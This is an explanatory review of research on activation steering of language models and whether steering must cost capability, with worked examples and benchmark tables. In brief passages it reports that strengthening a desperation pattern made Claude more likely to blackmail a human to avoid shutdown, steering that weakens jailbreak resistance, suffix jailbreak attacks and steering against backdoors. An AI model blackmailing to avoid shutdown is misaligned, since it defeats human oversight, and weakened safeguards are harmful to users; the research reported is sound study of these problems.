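# Must steering a language model cost it capability?

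## What is steering, and what would make its cost necessary?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers often want to change a model's behavior after training, for instance to make it refuse fewer requests or flatter its users less. One way is steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it runs. Strong enough steering usually makes the model less accurate or less coherent. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable or a fault of current methods.

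### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list is always the sum of the token's original numbers and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it only carries results from earlier layers to later ones. The attention part of each layer also copies information from one token's stream to another's, which is how earlier words influence later ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

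An activation is the contents of the stream at one layer and one token. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that many steering experiments use, has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with a direction and a length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). Steering relies on the hypothesis that some directions in this space correspond to concepts or behaviours, such as refusal or a cheerful tone, so that moving the activation along one brings out more of the behaviour.

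### Adding a vector

The basic operation is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector (the direction that represents the behaviour), and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

To see what the addition does, suppose an activation has three numbers instead of 4,096. Let h = (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. Suppose also that the rest of the model scores the next word "Sure" at half the first number and "Sorry" at the third number, so the scores are 2 and 0. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.12. Now add a refusal vector v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), of length 1, multiplied by α. At α = 1, the activation becomes (4, 3.6, 0.8) and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.23. At α = 5, the activation becomes (4,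 6, 4) and the probability reaches 0.88, so the model mostly refuses.

But steering has also doubled the second number, from 3 to 6. If another part of the network uses that number to carry a digit in a sum, the sum will now be wrong. Adding the vector (0, 0, 1) at α = 4 would have produced the same amount of refusal without affecting the arithmetic. Real models are much messier, because their later layers are not simple weighted sums and nobody has a list of what each direction represents.

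Researchers usually find v by comparing activations on contrasting texts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on the prompt "Love" and again on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second set from the first. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt, a method they named activation addition. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", whereas the unsteered model produced an insult. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of its continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector.

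A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair contains the same two-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of its opposite. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; one answer consents and the other does not. Writing h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations at the two answer letters, and N for the number of pairs, the vector is

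v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Whatever the two versions share cancels out. This method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They asked Llama 2 7B about eating only dessert at every meal. With a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) added, the model called it a great idea, and with the vector subtracted it recommended a balanced diet. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that averaging does not remove systematic differences in topic, style or length between the two sets of examples. These differences stay in the vector, like the stray second number above.

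Besides correcting a model, steering can test whether the model's internal patterns cause its behavior. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that strengthening the patterns for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail a human to avoid a shutdown.

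### How strong is a strong push?

A steering strength of 2 means little by itself, because α scales a vector that is then added to an activation, and the lengths of both vary. Activations in the residual stream generally get longer in later layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model studied in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the typical activation had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. A scaled vector of length 20 would be roughly a quarter of the activation's length at layer 22 and a tenth at layer 24.

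The remedy is to divide. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines relative strength as

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. The two pushes in the three-number example have η = 0.2 and η = 1. For a sense of scale, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), an experiment on fear in a model that handles images and text, found activations of length 244 to 391 and differences between emotional and neutral inputs of length 33 to 59. A push with η = 1 would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the researchers avoided that scale because they expected degenerate text from it.

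Ignoring the units of steering strength can produce false findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the same raw coefficient amounted to between 12% and 27% of the activation, with no clear relation to model size. In raw units, larger models looked steadily easier to steer. No significant trend remained when strength was measured relative to the activation and the layer and strength were chosen on separate data. Correcting the output measure or the choice of layer also removed the trend, so the units were only part of the problem.

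Relative strength measures the size of a push, but not how well its direction was chosen. Raj compared 109 CAA settings with random pushes of the same length. The CAA vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12 percentage points in the intended direction, while the random ones barely moved it. The same relative strength can also have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* scaled the push in proportion to the activation, and the output still became incoherent at layer 24.

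### Other ways to control behaviour

Steering is one of several ways to control a language model's behaviour. Prompting adds an instruction to the model's input, such as to be brief. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its weights, the numbers set by training. Output selection leaves the model unchanged and acts on its output, for instance by generating several answers and keeping the one that a scoring program rates highest, or by adjusting the next-token probabilities before each draw.

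Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Panickssery and colleagues computed a CAA vector in less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two. Prompting needs even less preparation and often works better than steering. Xenos and colleagues compared prompting and steering on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into a fluent and relevant answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, a plain instruction scored 0.97 out of 2 and their best steering method scored 0.78, though steering did better on their tests of truthfulness and personality.

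A system prompt and a CAA vector can work better together than alone. On questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown), Llama 2 13B with neither gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. The prompt raised this to 0.79, the vector to 0.83, and the two together to 0.93. The vector did not help with sycophancy, with or without the prompt.

These alternatives help show whether a loss of capability is necessary. If a steering vector makes a model worse at arithmetic, but a one-line instruction produces the same behaviour without that damage, then the behaviour does not require the damage.

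### Loss from the behaviour and loss from the method

Capability loss is a fall in performance on tasks that the control was not meant to change. Intrinsic loss is the part that follows from the wanted behaviour itself. Suppose a company wants its model to decline every question about doses of medicine, and a general-knowledge test asks for the usual maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. A model that follows the rule must lose the mark, whatever method the company used to make it comply.

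Suppose the same model, asked for 17 × 6, produces a string of repeated words. It could answer 102 and still follow a rule about medicine, so the damage comes from the steering method. This is collateral loss, and a better method could in principle remove it. Raj found an example when he steered Llama 3.1 to refuse less. Some of its answers never ended, though a model can refuse less and still finish its answers.

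The total loss is the sum of the intrinsic and collateral losses. Suppose the original model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and the rule requires it to decline 5 of those 80. The best version that follows the rule, keeping the original answers wherever the rule allows, scores 75. If the steered model scores 68, it has lost 12 points, of which 5 are intrinsic and 7 are collateral. In practice nobody observes the 75 directly, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from having to estimate it.

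The division also depends on how precisely the behaviour and the test are specified. A model told to answer everything in verse has no intrinsic loss if the examiner accepts the right number anywhere in the poem, but it scores zero if the examiner accepts only the bare number. Similarly, a rule covering "dangerous doses" instead of "doses" would not have affected the paracetamol question.

Raj calls the resulting trade-off a behaviour–capability frontier, meaning the most behavioural change obtainable at each level of capability loss. He traces this frontier for CAA. The frontier for all possible methods together would be at least as good, and any gap between the two is collateral loss that CAA causes and some other method would avoid.

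### Three things "necessary" could mean

People who say that controlling a model must make it less capable may mean quite different things, and an experiment can refute one of these claims without counting against another.

The boldest claim is that every intervention, however gentle, reduces some capability. One counterexample would refute it: an intervention that measurably changes the behaviour and leaves everything else at least as good as before. The wedding vector is a candidate. With it, GPT-2-XL predicted wedding-related text better and unrelated text about as well as before, and Turner and colleagues saw a negligible effect on a test of factual knowledge. But a test can only rule out losses larger than its margin of error, and only on the tasks it contains. A convincing refutation therefore needs small margins of error across a wide range of tasks, or an outright gain. Any intervention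 must alter the model's output probabilities, and KL divergence measures by how much, but this doesn't support the claim, because the altered distribution may be better.

Even if gentle steering doesn't reduce capability, every method might do so once control is strong enough. If "strong" refers to α, this is close to certain for steering by addition. Transformers rescale the activation before each layer uses it, so adding a vector many times longer than the activation leaves later layers with almost no information about the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that probability concentrates on a few tokens as α grows without limit.

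A larger α does not always give more control, however. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering on the target concept rises with α, peaks at a low to moderate value and then falls as the output degrades. So the claim is only interesting if "strength" means the behaviour achieved rather than the size of α. A single method could then refute it by bringing a behaviour to its ceiling (refusal of every request in the forbidden class, for example) with no loss on anything else, even if many other methods had failed.

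The remaining claim is that even the best possible method must reduce capability, making the loss intrinsic. To refute this for a given behaviour, someone has to produce one model that shows the behaviour in full and performs as well as the original everywhere else. Any method would do, including a long prompt or extensive fine-tuning. Supporting the claim is harder, because even if a hundred steering methods all damage the model, the next might not. It would take a demonstration that the behaviour excludes correct answers, as with the paracetamol question, or a theorem that covers every method. The answer can also differ between behaviours. Training or steering a model to stop agreeing with its users' mistakes excludes no correct answer, so if such a model gets worse at arithmetic, the loss is collateral.

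## How much capability do steered models lose?

Published measurements range from almost no loss to the near-total loss of arithmetic ability. The experiments differ in steering strength, target behaviour and test tasks, so no single figure describes steering in general. Several also included a plain instruction for the same behaviour, which helps to separate intrinsic from collateral loss.

### A commercial tool at its default strength

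In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to break each activation into many features, with only a few active at once. Users can then turn individual features up or down. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples that do and don't fit the request, looks for features that distinguish the two sets, and gives those features new values. The researchers used the steering strength Goodfire recommends.

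The experiment used 14 behaviours, including being humorous, concise, empathetic and misleading, and 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
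|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no control | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 points on the smaller model and 12 points on the larger, compared with the same models without any control. The drops usually cited, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, are measured from the prompted models.

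Some of the lost accuracy may come from responses that never gave an answer. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and most responses without one were incoherent. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that can no longer find the answer from one that rambles and never gives it. Either way, the user doesn't get the answer. Accuracy did fall with coherence. Responses with a coherence of about 1 were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those with a coherence of 5.

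On the 8B model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, so the behaviour didn't require at least that much of Auto Steer's loss. On the 70B model, the combination was more accurate but showed less of the behaviour, so the same argument doesn't work there. The prompt alone caused no measurable loss, but it also changed behaviour less than Auto Steer did, so its result can't show that the full change was possible without loss.

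### Choosing the strength under a loss budget

Testing a model at a default setting reveals little about what a careful user could achieve. In November 2026 Raj set a limit on capability loss and looked for the strongest useful steering within it. Raj used CAA on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to steer seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 combinations.

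For each behaviour, Raj first picked the layer at which CAA had the largest effect, without looking at capability. He then tried eight strengths there, from −2 to 2 in steps of a half, and measured accuracy on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene). A strength was acceptable under a loss budget ε if

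L ≥ −ε

on all three, where L is the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy. The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Among the acceptable strengths Raj took the one with the largest behavioural effect, or zero if none qualified. He then froze every choice and tested it on new questions. A setting survived if its behavioural effect was still reliably above zero and its accuracy still met the budget on all three benchmarks.

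Under the 1-point budget, 32 of the 56 combinations allowed no steering. Of the other 24, 23 kept their behavioural effect on new questions but only 9 stayed within the budget, a survival rate of 37.5%. Under a 3-point budget, 55 combinations allowed some steering and 40 survived (72.7%). Raising the budget to 5 points added little: all 56 allowed steering and 43 survived (76.8%). These percentages exclude combinations in which Raj's procedure applied no steering. Survivors made up 16%, 71% and 77% of all 56 combinations under the three budgets.

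The behavioural effects were very stable, averaging 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones, but the capability results did not carry over. Part of the reason is statistical, as Raj acknowledges for the 1-point budget. Suppose steering turns 60 wrong answers right and 60 right answers wrong in a test of 1,500 questions. Accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval for the change extends more than a point below zero, so the setting fails. Picking the strongest push that passes also favours pushes that passed by luck.

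So most of these combinations allow some steering with a loss of at most 3 points on these benchmarks. But a 12-point shift in the probability of one answer over another is modest control, and it doesn't show that CAA could raise a behaviour to its maximum without a larger loss.

Raj also tested two sets of controls stricter than the equal-length random vectors described earlier. For the first, he randomly swapped the positive and negative labels in the CAA examples, keeping the texts and procedure the same but making the difference between the two groups meaningless. For the second, he scaled random vectors until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector did, measured by KL divergence. The average effects of both sets were close to zero in every model. A CAA vector can therefore shift the behaviour by 12 points while a random vector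 that disturbs unrelated predictions equally hardly shifts it.

### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Settings that kept MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within the 3-point budget still reduced performance on other tests. Raj tried them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, and accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. The test had only 64 problems, so the figure for any one setting is rough, and just 14 of the 56 settings showed a fall clearly larger than chance. On Wikipedia passages, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next token, rose by 6.6% on average. It tended to rise more when the push was larger relative to the activation (a rank correlation of 0.82).

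Steering one behaviour also changed others. At a relative strength of 0.2, a vector for one of the seven behaviours shifted each of the other six by about 3.6 points on average when applied 42% of the way through the model, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths Raj tried. His selection procedure put most of the vectors for the three 32-layer models at that 42% depth, so the layers where steering works best may also be the ones where it affects other behaviours most.

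Free-form answers raised a different problem, which was that the behaviour itself didn't always transfer. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. For sycophancy the scores behaved as intended: 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj pushed. And steering for more refusal produced slightly less of it, 2.51 against 2.62. On Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 answers never ended when he steered refusal down, and 5 of 24 never ended when he steered hallucination up. A multiple-choice test would have missed these failures, because it never asks the model to finish a text. (The next section takes up what else the standard tests miss.)

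### What happens as the push gets stronger

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a much wider range of behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. Their 50 targets included double spacing, talking like a pirate, neuroticism, deception and impersonating Marie Curie. They built vectors the same way as CAA, added them at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100.

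Bas and Novak found that, for most behaviours, expression of the trait rose with steering strength up to a peak and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest strengths. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted answers. They scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages probably overstate the loss at a sensible strength, if they include strengths well past the peak. Bas and Novak ran no capability benchmark either, so their results show worse writing but not necessarily lost knowledge.

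Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured the steering strength at which damage begins. They steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. To check their automatic measures, they had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. For readability, positive strengths push towards simple language and negative ones towards complex language.

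| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

As steering strength increased, nearly all the change in simplicity came before most of the loss in quality. Simplicity reached its highest value at a strength of 0.5, where faithfulness had dropped by 0.02 and fluency hadn't dropped. Higher strengths made the summaries no simpler and eventually ruined them. In the other direction, a strength of −1 removed most of the simplicity and lowered each quality measure by 0.04. A strength of −2 made the summaries a little more complex and cut fluency to 0.38.

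The same data show how a test score can fall because steering worked as intended. At a steering strength of 1, an automatic score for similarity to human-written summaries fell from 0.60 to 0.54, although the judge's ratings of faithfulness hardly changed. Plainer words make a summary less similar to the human-written one, however good the summary is.

Other properties were harder to control without side effects. Steering for sentiment made models invent facts that fit the intended tone. At a strength of 1.5, Llama 3.2 1B's summary of an article about criticism of Finnair's flights in Ukrainian airspace described praise for the airline's efforts to reassure passengers. Toxic language, which the models' safety training discourages, typically appeared only above a strength of 2, when the summaries were already turning into strings of repeated words.

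On Gemma 3 12B, the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding an instruction to the prompt reduced that to 0.5. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given both an instruction and a vector became toxic at moderate strengths without breaking down completely, so toxic writing did not require the collapse seen under steering alone. Braun and colleagues found that prompting by itself had a negligible effect on quality. It gave weaker control than steering in small models and about the same control in large ones.

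Some of the largest losses come from an older experiment on refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and looked for features that were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped one of these features, fixing it at a high value.

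At a clamp value of 10, the model refused 91% of the harmful requests in the Wild Guard benchmark, up from 58%, and 41% of the harmless ones, up from 6%. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.6%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.5% to 70.0%. Raising the clamp value to 12 increased refusals of harmful requests by only 5 more points, to 96%, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 68%, and accuracy on both MMLU and GSM8K fell to about 36%.

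O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's answers to the benchmark questions. On MMLU, it had instead become much more likely to choose option C. A system prompt about safety kept both benchmark scores within about a point of the originals, but it raised refusal of harmful requests only to 70%.

The large losses came from the clamped feature, not from the SAE itself. An SAE rebuilds each activation from its features, and the copy is imperfect. When the researchers ran Phi-3 Mini on these copies without changing any feature, MMLU dropped from 68.8% to 66.5%, but TruthfulQA (a test of resistance to common misconceptions) rose from 65.0% to 66.3%, and GSM8K rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. The researchers say their steering runs added the copying error back in, which should cancel even these changes.

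### Small pushes that cost little

At lower settings, the same technique reduced capability far less. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini to 4 and tested it against a jailbreak attack that appends a machine-optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13%. The model's score fell by 3 points on MMLU but rose by 1 on TruthfulQA and 2 on GSM8K. However, the researchers had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who knew about the steering might do better.

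Llama 3.1 8B shows how suddenly the loss can arrive. These are the results for one of its refusal features:

| Clamp | Harmful requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

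Raising the steering strength to 1.5 increased refusal by 13 points and made the model no worse at mathematics. Going from 2.5 to 3.0 added 2 points of refusal, but the model lost nearly all of its mathematical ability. Testing only at 1.5 or only at 3.0 would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether steering damages reasoning.

Another result from 2024 points the same way. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, noticed that a CAA vector often fails to change what a model actually writes. They therefore trained a vector directly on pairs of full responses, one showing the target behaviour and one its opposite. Each training step adds the vector v, or its negative, to the activations and then adjusts v to reduce

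−log σ(dβ(R_T − R_O))

d is 1 when the step adds v and −1 when it subtracts v. R_T is the logarithm of the target response's probability with the push divided by its probability without it, and R_O is the same quantity for the opposite response. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the objective limits departures from the original model. Training thus makes the target response more likely under v and the opposite response more likely under −v.

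At multipliers of 1 and −1, Cao and colleagues' vectors left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. A multiplier of 1 has a more definite meaning here than in CAA, which has no point at which training tends to stop lengthening the vector. Here, the pull on v weakens as the two responses move apart, so the vector tends to stop growing once it separates them well. But the MMLU result can't rule out losses on other benchmarks, because MMLU was also among those that Raj's settings largely preserved while GSM8K fell by 10 points.

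### Why the results differ

Steering strength probably explains more of the disagreement than anything else. A clamp value of 12, a CAA coefficient of 2 and a multiplier of 1 on a trained vector are in different units, and of these studies only Raj's converts its settings to relative strength, so the results have to be compared by how much the behaviour changed. Scores on multiple-choice tests usually fell by a few points when researchers stopped at a partial change, as in Raj's 12-point shifts or the low clamps on Llama, and often by tens of points when they pushed the behaviour towards its ceiling with a single vector or feature. The readability results are an exception, since simplicity reached its ceiling with almost no loss.

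Behaviours also differ in how far they are from the model's default. Answers to MMLU questions are already formal and analytical, and Sprejer and colleagues found that steering for concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers left the 8B model's accuracy at about 61%. Steering for humorous or emotional answers lowered it to 32–33%, and steering for "educational and accessible" ones lowered it to 24.7%, no better than guessing among four options. An accessible explanation can still give the right answer, and the prompted model did much better, so this last loss is collateral. Steering for behaviours unrelated to safety can also reduce capability. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature that made Phi-3 Mini talk about philosophy, its benchmark scores could fall further than they had with the refusal feature.

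Bas and Novak found that steering's success also depended on the kind of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 for expressing the trait, and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Apparently, a vector can make a model anxious more easily than it can supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. Someone who insists on using steering for public figures will be tempted to steer more strongly, which will make the output less coherent.

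The choice of task matters because some tasks give errors more chances to spoil the answer. Raj scored MMLU as a plain multiple-choice test, whereas Sprejer and colleagues had their steered models write out their reasoning. GSM8K also needs a chain of correct steps. If steering added a 0.5% chance of a fatal error at each of 20 steps, it would spoil about 10% of the solutions, but only 0.5% of answers to one-step questions. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits Raj's GSM8K result and the sudden collapse on Llama.

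Larger models seem to tolerate steering better. The 70B model lost less than the 8B model under Auto Steer, and Braun and colleagues saw the same pattern in their summaries. The Auto Steer comparison is weak evidence, because the default strength may steer the larger model less. Size also doesn't explain all of the variation. Raj's four models are about the same size, yet under the 1-point budget, 4 of Mistral's 5 settings survived and none of Llama 2's 3 did.

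The quality of the steering direction also affects how much capability a model loses. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text collapsed. The clearest comparison comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who tested two refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B. With the first clamped to 2.0 or the second to 2.5, the model refused 76.5% of harmful Wild Guard requests. It also refused 8.5% of harmless requests with the first feature and 7.9% with the second. But it solved 77% of GSM8K problems with the first and only 39% with the second, so the extra 38-point loss was not necessary for that level of refusal.

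## What do the usual capability tests miss?

Researchers often cite an unchanged benchmark score as evidence that steering does no harm. But a steered model can keep its score on a multiple-choice test and still write worse answers, or give help it used to refuse. If the test has few questions, a real loss can also fall within the margin of error.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Researchers often score a multiple-choice question by counting the most likely answer letter as the model's answer and ignoring every other token. Suppose an unsteered model gives the correct answer, B, a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three letters 0.09. Steering lowers B to 0.04 and the others to 0.01 each, and the remaining 0.93 goes to tokens that make no sense at that point. B is still the most likely letter, so the score doesn't change. If the model had to write its answer, it would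 start with nonsense 93% of the time.

Written answers also run for hundreds of tokens, and one bad token can make the later ones worse, as in the answers that never ended in Raj's tests. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters to try to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Their paper, *Ghost Hunt*, warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

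### Three kinds of specificity

Even a good test of written answers covers only abilities, and steering can also change how willing a model is to use them. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, call a steering method specific if it changes the target property and nothing else. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
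- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours stay as they were. If the aim is to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests, it should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also hold on unusual or adversarial inputs.

For each kind, they subtract the original model's score from the steered model's. They also reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included some check of fluency or benchmark accuracy, two included a check of related behaviours (one only partial), and none included a check of robustness.

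The main experiment was on overrefusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. It compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Difference in means works like CAA. A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two sets of examples. The supervised vector comes from training on good responses, and ReFT-r1 combines that training with a probe. Partial orthogonalisation finds one direction for overrefusal and another for justified refusal, removes what they share from the overrefusal direction, and then deletes the remaining direction from the model's activations.

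All five methods had a fair chance to protect justified refusals. Goyal and Daumé gave the other four methods extra training examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, and they chose a steering strength that balanced answering harmless requests against refusing harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with changes in percentage points:

| Method | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses under jailbreaks |
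|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43% | 55% | 45% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference in means | +15 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +32 | 0 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised vector | −21 | −8 | +3 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +57 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |

Only the last column shows that partial orthogonalisation made the model easier to jailbreak. The model still answered every harmless request, its benchmark scores hardly moved, and it gave safe responses to 94% of harmful requests. But when harmful requests included jailbreak text, which tries to get around a model's safeguards, the method lowered the share of safe responses from 55% to 30%. The other three models also became easier to jailbreak under every method, by 5 to 18 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 8 to 15 for Llama 3.2 3B and 10 to 16 for Gemma 2 2B.

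A model could answer the question about the prop knife and still refuse a disguised request for a real weapon, so when steering weakens that refusal, the loss is collateral. Goyal and Daumé suggest why the methods cause it. When they plotted Qwen's activations at one layer in two dimensions, harmful requests with jailbreak text lay close to harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also make it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones. This is plausible, but a plot of one layer in one model is weak evidence for it.

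Some of their other results show that a single score can mislead. The supervised vector badly damaged Qwen. MMLU fell by 29 points, GSM8K fell from 19% to 2%, and perplexity rose from about 4 to 16. Yet the share of safe responses to harmful requests rose by 5 points, perhaps because a model that writes nonsense gives no useful help. Gemma scored zero on GSM8K before steering, mainly because its answers didn't follow the required format. Its score stayed at zero under every method, so it couldn't show whether steering did damage. Goyal and Daumé had to regrade Gemma's answers with more lenient rules before they could say that the steered and unsteered models did about equally well.

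A second experiment steered models to trust a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. The steered models followed the document more often, kept their fluency and benchmark scores, and could still answer from memory without one. But they also became more likely to be misled by irrelevant text, so the problem isn't limited to refusal or jailbreaks.

### Changes in behaviours that nobody targeted

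Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviours. They used five steering methods, including CAA, on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The targets were complying with harmful requests, hallucinating less and showing less social bias. After steering for one target, they tested the model on 17 datasets, which also covered reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations. They call the total amount of unintended change entanglement:

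Entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring stops a rise on one dataset from cancelling a fall on another. A low value can still hide a large change. If the score on one of 16 datasets changes by 40 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is only 10.

Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a score for social behaviour fell by 76%. Testing only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes. Both reasoning datasets are also multiple-choice, so they might not detect damage to longer written work.

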